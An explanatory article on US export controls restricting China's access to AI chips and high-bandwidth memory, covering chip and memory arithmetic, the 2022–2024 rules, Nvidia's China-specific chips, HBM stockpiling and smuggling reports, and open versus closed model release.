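# US and Chinese approaches to frontier AI: chip and memory export controls, efficient models, and open versus commercial release

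## Computing power, memory and model weights

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence, and in December 2024 it extended the restrictions to the high-bandwidth memory that those chips need. Chinese companies have kept building models, many of them designed to use less computation and memory, and they mostly release them for anyone to download. The leading US companies mostly keep their models private and sell access. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026), an industry analyst's comparison, found that all 17 Chinese models it covered were available for download, while 64% of the 42 US models were not. People disagree about whether the controls caused the Chinese strategy and whether the country with more computing power will be the first to build artificial general intelligence.

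### The chip and the memory beside it

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. To produce text, a chip uses these numbers to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the input, adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the US company Nvidia designs most of those. A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel.

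The processor has room for very little data. A model's weights take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, so they sit in separate memory and have to move to the processor whenever a calculation needs them. In an ordinary computer, they would cross the motherboard through fairly narrow channels. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same basic kind of memory, DRAM, but packages it differently. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), the manufacturer stacks several dies, which are single pieces of memory silicon, joins them with tiny vertical connections, puts a control die at the bottom, and mounts the stack right next to the processor on a shared base. The short distance leaves space for a thousand or more parallel connections. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, by the Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026), gives a bandwidth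 of 1,638 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for one of the slower grades of the newest HBM and 51 GB/s for a standard memory module.

| HBM generation | Year introduced | Maximum bandwidth per stack | Most dies per stack | Nvidia chip that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 GB/s | 4 | none |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 GB/s | 8 | V100 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 GB/s | 12 | A100 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s | 12 | H100 |
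| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 GB/s | 16 | B100 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 GB/s | 16 | R100 |

*Figures from Ma and Patterson.*

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks are hard to make. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, account for 97% of production. AI Frontiers estimates that HBM now makes up half the production cost of an AI chip.

Even so, memory has fallen behind calculation speed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit calculation speed doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of the attached memory took more than three years to double. The H100, a 2022 chip and the usual yardstick in export debates, has 80 GB of HBM. By Nvidia's specifications, it can read 3,350 GB from that memory per second and do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations in the same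 time. Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that this is roughly 295 operations for every byte read, so a task that needs fewer leaves arithmetic units idle.

### Training and inference

Training is far above that line. The chip applies each weight it fetches to a large batch of text at once, so it does many calculations per byte, and arithmetic speed limits the pace. Communication between chips is a second limit, because a large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account of training a 70-billion-parameter model on a Swiss supercomputer with up to 4,096 GPUs, reports that once the software ran correctly, this communication became the main bottleneck, ahead of peak calculation speed. After much tuning, the team kept about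 80% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given. A chip with fast arithmetic but slow links is therefore worse for training than its peak calculation speed suggests.

Inference, the running of a finished model, has two phases. First the chip reads the user's prompt. It can process all the prompt's tokens together, so this phase behaves much like training. Then it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it, and it has to fetch the weights from memory again for every token. Each parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip does one operation per byte fetched. The H100 could do 295 in the time it takes to fetch a byte. Singh concludes that no improvement in software can make the chip use more than a fraction of one percent of its arithmetic capacity while it serves a single user.

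This gives a simple ceiling on speed for one user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

If a model has 30 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, and uses all of them for every token, the H100 must read 30 GB per token. Its memory bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s therefore limits it to about 112 tokens per second. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would not change this limit. Storing each parameter in half a byte would double it, and so would a design that reads only half of the parameters for each token (the idea behind "mixture of experts" models). Faster memory also raises the limit. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor die as the H100, according to the think tank IFP, but six HBM stacks of a newer type, compared with the H100's five. Its bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s raises the limit for the same model to 160 tokens per second.

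Real systems stay below the ceiling. Patel and Singh (2026) tabulate it for a range of chips in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. They point out that it does not account for scheduling delays, calculating attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) or reading the conversation so far. The last of these matters most for a company with many customers.

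### Many users and the KV cache

To choose the next token, a model compares it with every earlier token in the conversation. Recomputing all those earlier tokens each time would be very wasteful, so the system stores two sets of numbers for each, a "key" and a "value". This store is the KV cache. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the layers and heads are repeated units of the model's design. For Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, Singh gets 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. That sounds small until the conversation reaches 128,000 tokens, when the cache takes up 42 GB, more than half of an H100's memory.

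Serving many users together spreads the cost of reading the weights, since the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for everyone's next token. It can't do that with the caches. Each user has a different conversation, and the chip must read all of them at every step. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, puts this into one formula:

total tokens per second ≤ users × bandwidth ÷ (weights + users × cache per user)

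An exercise in the same chapter uses a 30-billion-parameter model whose cache takes 100 kilobytes per token, or 0.82 GB for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. The figures below are for this model on a single H100.

| Users at once | Tokens in each conversation | Held in memory and reread at each step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 30.8 GB | 109 | 109 |
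| 16 | 8,192 | 43.1 GB | 78 | 1,240 |
| 60 | 8,192 | 79.2 GB | 42 | 2,540 |
| 3 | 131,072 | 69.3 GB | 48 | 145 |

The chip produces 23 times as much text with sixty users as with one, which is why providers group their customers' requests. But sixty users also fill the memory, and if their conversations are sixteen times as long, only three users fit. Long conversations are now normal, because models that "reason" before answering, or work through a task as agents, produce a lot of text that the customer may never read. The memory used by conversations is the term in the formula that Chinese laboratories later worked hardest to shrink.

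Measurements on newer hardware are consistent with this. *Exstill* (2026) timed a model on Nvidia's B300, which reads memory at 8,000 GB/s, with conversations of about 16,000 tokens. Each extra user added 0.28 milliseconds to everyone's wait for the next token, and the paper calculates that 0.23 milliseconds of this was spent reading that user's cache. The cache made up half of the bytes read with one user and 30 of the 32 GB with sixteen.

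### How US law controls and measures a chip

US export controls usually require exporters to apply for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of sensitive goods and technologies and decides which destinations require a licence for each. An exporter of AI chips must state their computing performance in the application and attach a purchase order, and if BIS approves, it generally limits the quantity to the amount ordered. If its policy is to refuse, the licence requirement works as a ban. The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also covers resale from one foreign country to another and transfers inside a country, and lets BIS issue final rules without first consulting the public. The Entity List names foreign organisations that US companies may not do business with unless they get a special licence, which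 is hard to obtain. The foreign direct product rule, as AI Frontiers explains it, gives BIS authority over goods made abroad with US technology or software, so BIS can regulate a processor made in Taiwan or memory made in South Korea.

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a number called total processing performance, or TPP. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a BIS rule that reprints the full entry for AI chips, defines it as

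TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the length of the numbers in bits, where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Datasheet speeds already include this doubling, so TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. For the H100, that is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. Its 8-bit speed is twice as high, but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. Under the February 2025 wording of the export rules, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence, and chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 can need one too if their performance per square millimetre is high enough.

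The rule counts only a chip's ordinary ("dense") speed, but datasheets can list a higher one. The H100's product page lists an 8-bit speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second, which would give a TPP of nearly 32,000. According to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet, this is the speed "with sparsity", when the chip can skip zeros in a fixed pattern, and the dense speed is half as high.

The TPP formula does not include memory. The H100 and H200 use the same processor, so they have the same TPP, even though the H200's faster memory raises its maximum text-generation speed by 43%. TPP is a reasonable guide to a chip's usefulness for training, leaving aside the links between chips, but a poor guide to its usefulness for inference. BIS assesses HBM sold separately from a processor by its bandwidth per square millimetre instead.

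### Open and closed models

Once training ends, the weights are a file, and the developer decides who gets a copy. The developer of a closed model doesn't release the file. Customers send text to servers run by the developer or a cloud partner and receive text back. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the file for download.

Many people loosely call the second kind "open source", a term that in software means users get everything needed to rebuild the program. Most developers who release model weights withhold the training data and training code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but can't reproduce it. RedMonk uses "open weight" only for models whose licence restricts what users may do, such as Meta's Llama, and "fully open" for models whose weights come under a standard open-source licence, whether or not the data does. The broader and more common use of "open weight"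 covers both.

Unlike a paying customer of a closed model, someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it on their own machines, so that no prompt reaches the developer, and can study its internal workings. They can also train it further on their own data, including to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. If the licence allows it, they can sell access to the model in competition with its developer. The developer of a closed model can raise its prices, block a country, close an abuser's account or retire a model that turns out to be unsafe, but developers have no such control over copies that people have already downloaded.

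Anyone who downloads an open-weight model still needs hardware to run it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters, and at one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of more than eight H100s. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the complete model can run on a server costing about $10,000, producing nearly 20 tokens per second for one request at a time. A company that wants to serve a million people with the same free weights still needs to buy HBM.

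### Artificial general intelligence

AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades systems by how well and how broadly they perform instead of setting a single threshold. Its "competent" level requires a system to match at least the median skilled adult over a wide range of non-physical tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and divides it into ten cognitive abilities that can be tested separately. A system might pass those tests and still be unable to hold down most jobs, so it would not meet OpenAI's definition. Companies also use the term without defining it. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek, for example, write that the leading models of 2024 narrowed the gap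 to AGI, but don't say what AGI is. These uses roughly share the idea of an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, which is precise enough for comparing two countries' prospects but not for settling which of them reached AGI first.

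## 2022 to 2024: the first controls limit processors

Before October 2022, US controls on Chinese computing mostly targeted named companies, such as the telecoms manufacturer Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that covered all of China. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required licences for fast AI chips, the machines that make them and some work that Americans did for China's chip industry. BIS would deny most applications by default.

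### What the October 2022 rule restricted

A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, had to reach 4,800, which takes 300 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Its links to other chips also had to carry at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions. Nvidia's A100, the company's main data-centre chip before the H100, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has links of exactly 600 GB/s, so BIS had set the thresholds just low enough to cover it. The link threshold excluded traffic to and from "volatile memories", which include HBM, so a chip's memory bandwidth had no effect on whether it needed a licence.

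The rule also targeted China's ability to make such chips itself. Exporters needed a licence for certain advanced chipmaking machines, and for any item under US export jurisdiction, however ordinary, that they knew would help a Chinese factory make advanced chips. "Advanced" meant the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer for processors, 18 nanometres or finer for DRAM (the memory inside HBM), and 128 layers or more for flash storage. The Congressional Research Service notes that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, reportedly recalculated the features of its chips to fall outside the DRAM limit.

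US citizens and permanent residents, wherever they lived, needed a licence even to ship or service foreign-made equipment for such a factory. When a member of the public later warned BIS that some engineers would give up their US nationality to keep working in China, BIS replied that those engineers should not assume they could come back.

Another provision covered parts for Chinese supercomputers, which the rule defined as systems capable of at least 100 million billion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. The provision could apply to chips that were too slow to need a licence on their own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including supercomputing centres and the surveillance companies SenseTime and Megvii. According to a BIS summary, the equipment controls took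 effect immediately, the limits on Americans' work on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October.

BIS gave mainly military reasons for the controls. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, develop autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS considered a ban on military customers alone insufficient because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it hard to tell which purchases would reach the armed forces.

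### The theory of the policy and the first objections

*Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies three aims behind the 2022 and 2023 rules: cutting China off from advanced AI chips, keeping it from buying or making alternatives, and limiting US companies' losses by letting them sell less advanced products there. This strategy can work only if computing power matters a great deal, the United States and its allies control the supply, and China needs years to replace what it can no longer buy.

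All of these premises came up in the 43 public comments on the October 2022 rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

BIS argued that models trained on advanced chips could improve weapons design and military decisions. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computation large AI models require doubles every 6 to 10 months, much faster than chips improve, so developers at the frontier need both newer chips and more of them. The military case for controls was less clear. One commenter pointed out that China's weapons mostly run on older chips made in China. BIS conceded that some do, but replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons need advanced ones. That is a good argument for controlling supercomputers, but it doesn't show how much military advantage a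 better language model would bring.

**The United States and its allies control the supply.** BIS said that it had chosen "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make. Many of these come from outside the United States, so BIS used the foreign direct product rule to cover them. The October 2022 rule was a unilateral US measure, but the Netherlands and Japan also make essential chipmaking machines, so the United States later negotiated similar controls with both governments. Even so, industry sources told CSIS that Huawei, the chip manufacturer SMIC and others kept obtaining US equipment through shell companies and partner firms.

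A sceptical commenter expected that China would probably manage to make the chips it needed, "at significant cost and on a slower timeline". Supporters of the controls could have agreed with that prediction. They differed from sceptics over whether the delay was worth the drawbacks, which included a stronger incentive for China to build its own industry. Another commenter reported that the rule had already given China's materials suppliers "a significant boost". BIS accepted that Chinese companies might fill gaps in the market and said it would adjust the controls as needed.

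China already had an incentive to build its own chips before the controls. The Congressional Research Service dates the country's goal of a world-leading chip industry by 2030 to a 2014 government policy. But the controls could change demand, because a Chinese company that would have bought from Nvidia now had a reason to try a domestic chip, even if it was worse.

Lost revenue was the other main objection. Commenters argued that US companies often spend what they earn in China on research, so a policy meant to protect the US lead could weaken it. Some worried that foreign competitors would take over the sales. US law requires the government to consider such effects. BIS said it shared the concern about unilateral controls but couldn't let this outweigh national security.

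One commenter quoted the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, as saying that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible". BIS called its rule consistent with that policy. This goal is broader than keeping chips away from the Chinese military. It also makes the revenue objection harder to dismiss, because the size of the lead depends on how fast US companies advance as well as on how much China slows down.

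### Slower links: the A800 and H800

Nvidia responded by customising the A100 and H100 for China as the A800 and H800, cutting the speed of the links between chips to 400 GB/s, according to the Congressional Research Service. The A100's links carry 600 GB/s and the H100's 900 GB/s. A chip needed a licence only if it met the conditions for both calculating speed and link speed, so Nvidia could sell the H800 without one, even though it calculated as fast as an H100, at more than three times the speed threshold. DeepSeek later used the H800 for its language model.

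Slow links between chips delay training. Data that takes one second to pass between two H100s takes 2.25 seconds between two H800s. But engineers can offset some of this delay by having the chips calculate while they wait for data, or by dividing the model so that the chips exchange less data. After watching the market for a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips its rule did not cover could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

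Chinese companies had that year to buy them. A 2020 Chinese antitrust decision may also have helped them, because it required Nvidia to let customers in China buy a year's supply of its GPUs. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this condition could support stockpiling.

### October 2023: total speed and density

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a new test for chips. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), states that the rule drops the speed of the links between chips as a criterion. One of the replies to commenters in the rule itself states the opposite, but the binding text contains no such criterion. BIS also replaced the old measure of processing speed with total processing performance (TPP), because commenters had complained that "operation" had no agreed definition.

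TPP alone would have left an obvious way out. A company could split a fast chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and sell them together. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The area includes all processor dies made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a die of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. If Nvidia cut it into quarters, each would have a TPP of only 3,950, but the density would still be 19.4. The rule set these limits for data-centre chips:

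| TPP | Performance density | To export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | notify BIS, which decides within 25 days whether a licence is needed |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | notify BIS, which decides within 25 days whether a licence is needed |

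The A800 and H800 now exceeded the limit, regardless of the speed of their chip-to-chip links. Consumer chips with a TPP below 4,800 remained exempt from these controls, and companies could export some gaming chips above that threshold to China after notifying the US government.

BIS also tried to stop restricted chips from reaching China through other countries. The new rule required a licence to sell them to any company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever the buyer was located. It also extended the presumption of denial to the other countries under a US arms embargo.

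### The H20: a slow chip with fast memory

Nvidia announced the H20 for China in November 2023. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a modified H100 with HBM3 memory and fewer processor cores, suited to inference. Its commonly quoted speed is 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, about a seventh of the H100's.

The chip's TPP of 2,368 follows from the rule. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more could avoid even the notification requirement only if its density was below 1.6, which would take more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, nearly twice the area of an H100 die. Below 2,400, the density had to stay under 3.2. At a TPP of 2,368, that required a die larger than 740 square millimetres. A die the size of the H100's, 814 square millimetres, gives a density of 2.9. The density rule thus gave Nvidia an incentive to use a large,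 expensive die with little computing power for its size.

The rules did not limit memory and no longer limited the speed of links between chips. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 the same link speed as the H100 and more memory.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Links | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling for one user, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,990 | 600 GB/s | 80 GB | 2,040 GB/s | 68 |
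| A800 | 312 trillion | 4,990 | 400 GB/s | 80 GB | 2,040 GB/s | 68 |
| H100 | 990 trillion | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 112 |
| H800 | 990 trillion | 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 112 |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,370 | 900 GB/s | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | 133 |

*Commonly quoted specifications for the versions with the fastest links. The last column is memory bandwidth divided by 30 GB, for a model with 30 billion one-byte parameters and an empty cache.*

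For a single user, the H20 can generate text 19% faster than an H100. Its larger memory gives it a further advantage when it serves many users. With conversations of 8,192 tokens, the H20 has room for 80 users of this model and can produce at most about 3,350 tokens per second in total, compared with 60 users and 2,540 tokens per second on the H100. At each step, the H20 takes about 24 milliseconds to read the weights and caches and 16 to do the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, so reading from memory still limits its speed.

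This advantage disappears when each byte read from memory requires more calculation. With 400 users in short conversations of about 1,000 tokens, the arithmetic alone would take the H20 about 81 milliseconds per step, while the H100 would finish the whole step in about 21. The H20 also reads prompts slowly, taking at least 1.7 seconds for an 8,192-token prompt, compared with a quarter of a second on the H100. It is therefore good for writing long answers but poor for most other AI work.

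The H20 is weakest at training. A run that takes a month on a cluster of H100s would take more than six months on the same number of H20s, if both used the same share of their peak computing speed. A developer could instead buy nearly seven times as many chips, but would have to power and synchronize them all. The handicap also grows over time, because the thresholds are fixed while chips sold elsewhere keep improving. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips released through 2025 at 23.6 times.

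The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had revised the thresholds to make sure they covered chips for AI training, and by that standard it succeeded. But facial recognition, target recognition and jamming, all among the dangers BIS had listed, depend on running trained models. For some of that work, China could still buy the H20, which had faster memory than the H100 and stayed outside the licence requirements until 2025. Neither rule banned sales of HBM to China as a whole. According to CSIS, Chinese companies bought it in massive volumes, and Huawei got most of the HBM for its own AI chips from Samsung.

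## December 2024: the ban on high-bandwidth memory

The processor rules of 2022 and 2023 kept the fastest finished chips out of China, but a Chinese company could still design its own processor and buy the high-bandwidth memory for it abroad. Huawei did this with its Ascend AI chips. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of the memory as well.

### Why regulators turned to memory

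Memory companies make HBM stacks in their own factories, and a packaging company joins the stacks to the processor near the end of production. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two processor dies and eight stacks in one package, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. A chip designer therefore has to buy the stacks separately, and a regulator can control that purchase even when the processor comes from a Chinese factory. The regulator also has few sellers to watch, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all HBM. According to Wang's *Export Controls and HBM*, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main hope for producing its own HBM, had only just begun to mass-produce HBM2, which Samsung has made since 2016.

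BIS gave similar reasons in the text of the rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It wrote that faster processors need matching increases in memory capacity and bandwidth, and that controlling HBM would slow China's efforts to make its own AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. BIS also warned that AI models could support powerful cyberattacks and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, dangers that had been less prominent in 2022.

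### The density thresholds

The rule measures HBM by its "memory bandwidth density":

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre needs a licence for export to China. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. It chose density rather than bandwidth alone because chip designers could otherwise have avoided the limit by using more small, slow stacks at little extra cost.

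BIS presumes denial of a license if the buyer is a Chinese company, and the license requirement also covers such a company's purchases in other countries. BIS presumes approval for foreign-owned companies operating in China. Samsung and SK Hynix also have to comply, because they use US machines and so fall under the foreign direct product rule.

Under *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, a supplier from the United States or an allied country can sell HBM stacks below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre without a licence. It can sell them only to the company that designed the chip they will go into, not to a distributor, and must ship them straight to the packaging site. The finished chip must stay below the thresholds for AI processors. If the packaging company is not from the United States or an allied country, it must return the finished chips to the supplier, which counts the stacks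 inside. If more than 1% are missing, the supplier must find out why before shipping more. If it can't, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days.

BIS did not publish a list showing how the rule treats each HBM generation. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* estimates that a stack covers 100 to 125 square millimetres, which gives the following bandwidth densities at each generation's maximum bandwidth.

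| Generation | Bandwidth per stack | Estimated density, GB/s per mm² | Sale to a Chinese chip designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 (2016) | 307 GB/s | 2.5–3.1 | possible under the exception |
| HBM2E (2019) | 461 GB/s | 3.7–4.6 | licence, presumption of denial |
| HBM3 (2022) | 819 GB/s | 6.6–8.2 | licence, presumption of denial |
| HBM3E (2023) | 1,254 GB/s | 10.0–12.5 | licence, presumption of denial |

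HBM3E, the newest generation on sale when the rule came out, has at least three times the permitted bandwidth density. HBM2E is closer to the limit, but a stack running at HBM2E's maximum bandwidth would have to cover 140 square millimetres to qualify for the exception. US officials confirmed to CSIS that they meant to let China keep buying HBM2, subject to checks on who uses it and for what.

### Chipmaking machines and the 140 companies

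A ban on HBM stacks would achieve little if China could buy the machines to make them. A BIS briefing, *Revisions/Additions to Advanced Computing & SME Rule* (2024), lists 24 newly controlled types of chipmaking tool. Some are specific to HBM, including one kind of etching machine that cuts the deep, narrow holes for the vertical connections between dies and another that removes silicon from the back of a wafer to expose the ends of those connections.

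BIS also changed its definition of advanced DRAM, which determines whether a Chinese memory factory falls under the strict limits of 2022. Manufacturers could stay outside the old 18-nanometre limit and still increase memory density by using more compact cells or stacking dies. Under the new definition, DRAM is advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. For a stack, the density is the total capacity divided by the footprint, so each additional die raises it.

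BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to equipment made abroad that contains a chip made with US tools. Because US tools are so common in chip factories, BIS presumes that every chip was made with them. CSIS calls this a remarkable expansion that could conceivably cover all chipmaking equipment made anywhere. In practice, the rule mainly affects companies in allied countries, which have more to lose by breaking US law than Chinese companies do.

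A second rule, published at the same time, added 140 organisations in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to the Entity List. Most were Chinese equipment makers and their subsidiaries. The additions also included XMC, a chip manufacturer that CSIS identifies as Huawei's main partner for making HBM. But BIS let XMC keep buying less advanced equipment under a new exception, provided that sellers notify BIS in advance and XMC does not use the equipment to make advanced chips. CSIS doubts this will work, since XMC could buy machines for older products and later use them for HBM.

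Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly BIS applies these rules, because it publishes few of the advisory opinions it gives to companies that ask about particular sales. Industry sources told CSIS that in recent years these opinions had greatly expanded the range of equipment that companies could legally sell to China.

### The stockpile

Chinese companies had months of warning before the ban. CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for HBM in February 2024, shortly after American commentators had suggested HBM as a logical next target for export controls. In August, after press reports of a coming ban, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM. One of its sources put China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue at about 30% for the first half of the year. Wang gives 20% for 2024 as a whole, and estimates that Chinese-designed AI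 chips accounted for only about 1% of the HBM used worldwide, which suggests that Chinese companies stored much of what they bought.

The rule took effect on 2 December but gave sellers of HBM another month, until 31 December, to comply, so anything Samsung shipped in between was legal. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese companies had bought 6 million Samsung stacks before the announcement and bought 7 million more in that month. Huawei's Ascend 910C, whose memory bandwidth is comparable to the H100's, uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. If the ban had applied immediately, the stockpile would have been enough for 750,000.

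In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) give the same total but divide it differently. They count 11.4 million stacks directly from Samsung, including the 7 million in December, and attribute the rest to other suppliers and routes. This agreement only weakly confirms the total, because AI Frontiers relies on SemiAnalysis elsewhere in its article.

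The figure of 1.6 million chips also assumes that packaging wastes no memory. In a separate estimate of China's own production, AI Frontiers assumes that only 70% of packaged chips work. At that rate, the stockpile would yield about 1.1 million working chips. The market research firm TrendForce cites CSIS's industry sources as saying that Huawei believed it had enough HBM for a full year of production. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out around the end of 2025, but in February 2026 AI Frontiers still described it as Huawei's main supply.

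### Memory already attached to a processor

The HBM control does not apply to a package that contains both memory and a processor if its "dominant function" is processing. BIS treats the whole package as a processor and judges it by TPP and performance density, because it considered the existing chip controls enough for such products. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20, which contains HBM, in China, while Huawei could no longer buy the same kind of memory for a competing chip.

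The exclusion also gave sellers a way to disguise memory. If someone attaches HBM to a processor too slow to need a licence, the package can pass as a slow chip, and a buyer in China can remove the memory. BIS had foreseen a simpler version, and the rule still restricts HBM attached to a die that only controls the memory. But it has no specific provision for HBM attached to a working processor that the buyer doesn't want.

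*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, April 2025) reported that this was already happening. It said that Samsung's distributor in Greater China supplied HBM2E to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip-design company, which had it packaged with a cheap processor and shipped to China. Its evidence included a steep rise in the distributor's revenue after the ban. According to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, Faraday denied breaking export rules or having ties to Huawei, and its president said that nobody could recover HBM in this way. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis believed that the shipments had stopped, because revenues were back to normal, but thought that other smuggling might continue.

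In November 2026 The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, as summarised in Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026), reported that the technique was catching on among smugglers. A broker in Shenzhen said a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei had told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and had asked some of those customers to find the memory themselves. Both South Korean companies said they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

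TechRadar points out that the report relies on anonymous dealers and cites no shipment volumes or seizures. If the broker's price is right, memory for a chip that needs eight units would cost $32,000, which suggests that smugglers bring in far less than Chinese companies want. Some of the price increase may be due to the AI industry's demand for HBM, which has raised memory prices worldwide, rather than to the ban.

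Sources disagree about whether the exports are illegal. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* treats them as technically legal, and Patel, Nishball and Xie took the same view of the earlier shipments. TechRadar argues that processing can hardly be the dominant function of a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. TechRadar's reading fits the wording of the rule better, but it is hard to enforce, because officers would have to establish why someone bought a processor, which is more difficult than checking its speed on a datasheet.

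### Disputes with Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea

The equipment rules depend heavily on allies. BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from much of its new authority over foreign-made machines, reasoning that their governments can control such exports themselves. Patel and colleagues complain that those governments often match new US controls about six months later, or not at all. Meanwhile, Chinese companies place rush orders, and Japanese suppliers earn higher margins on sales that US competitors have to refuse.

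The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with ultraviolet light. According to CSIS, the US thresholds cover its Twinscan NXT:2000i and anything better, so some older machines remain available to China. A factory can use these older machines for finer patterns than they were built for by printing a layer in several passes, though this is slower and causes more defects. Access to them matters a good deal for memory, which depends less on the newest lithography than processors do. Micron was competitive without the newest lithography and did not plan to start using it until 2025. The rule also leaves out machines for hybrid bonding, a way of joining dies that makes stacks thinner and will probably be important for future HBM.

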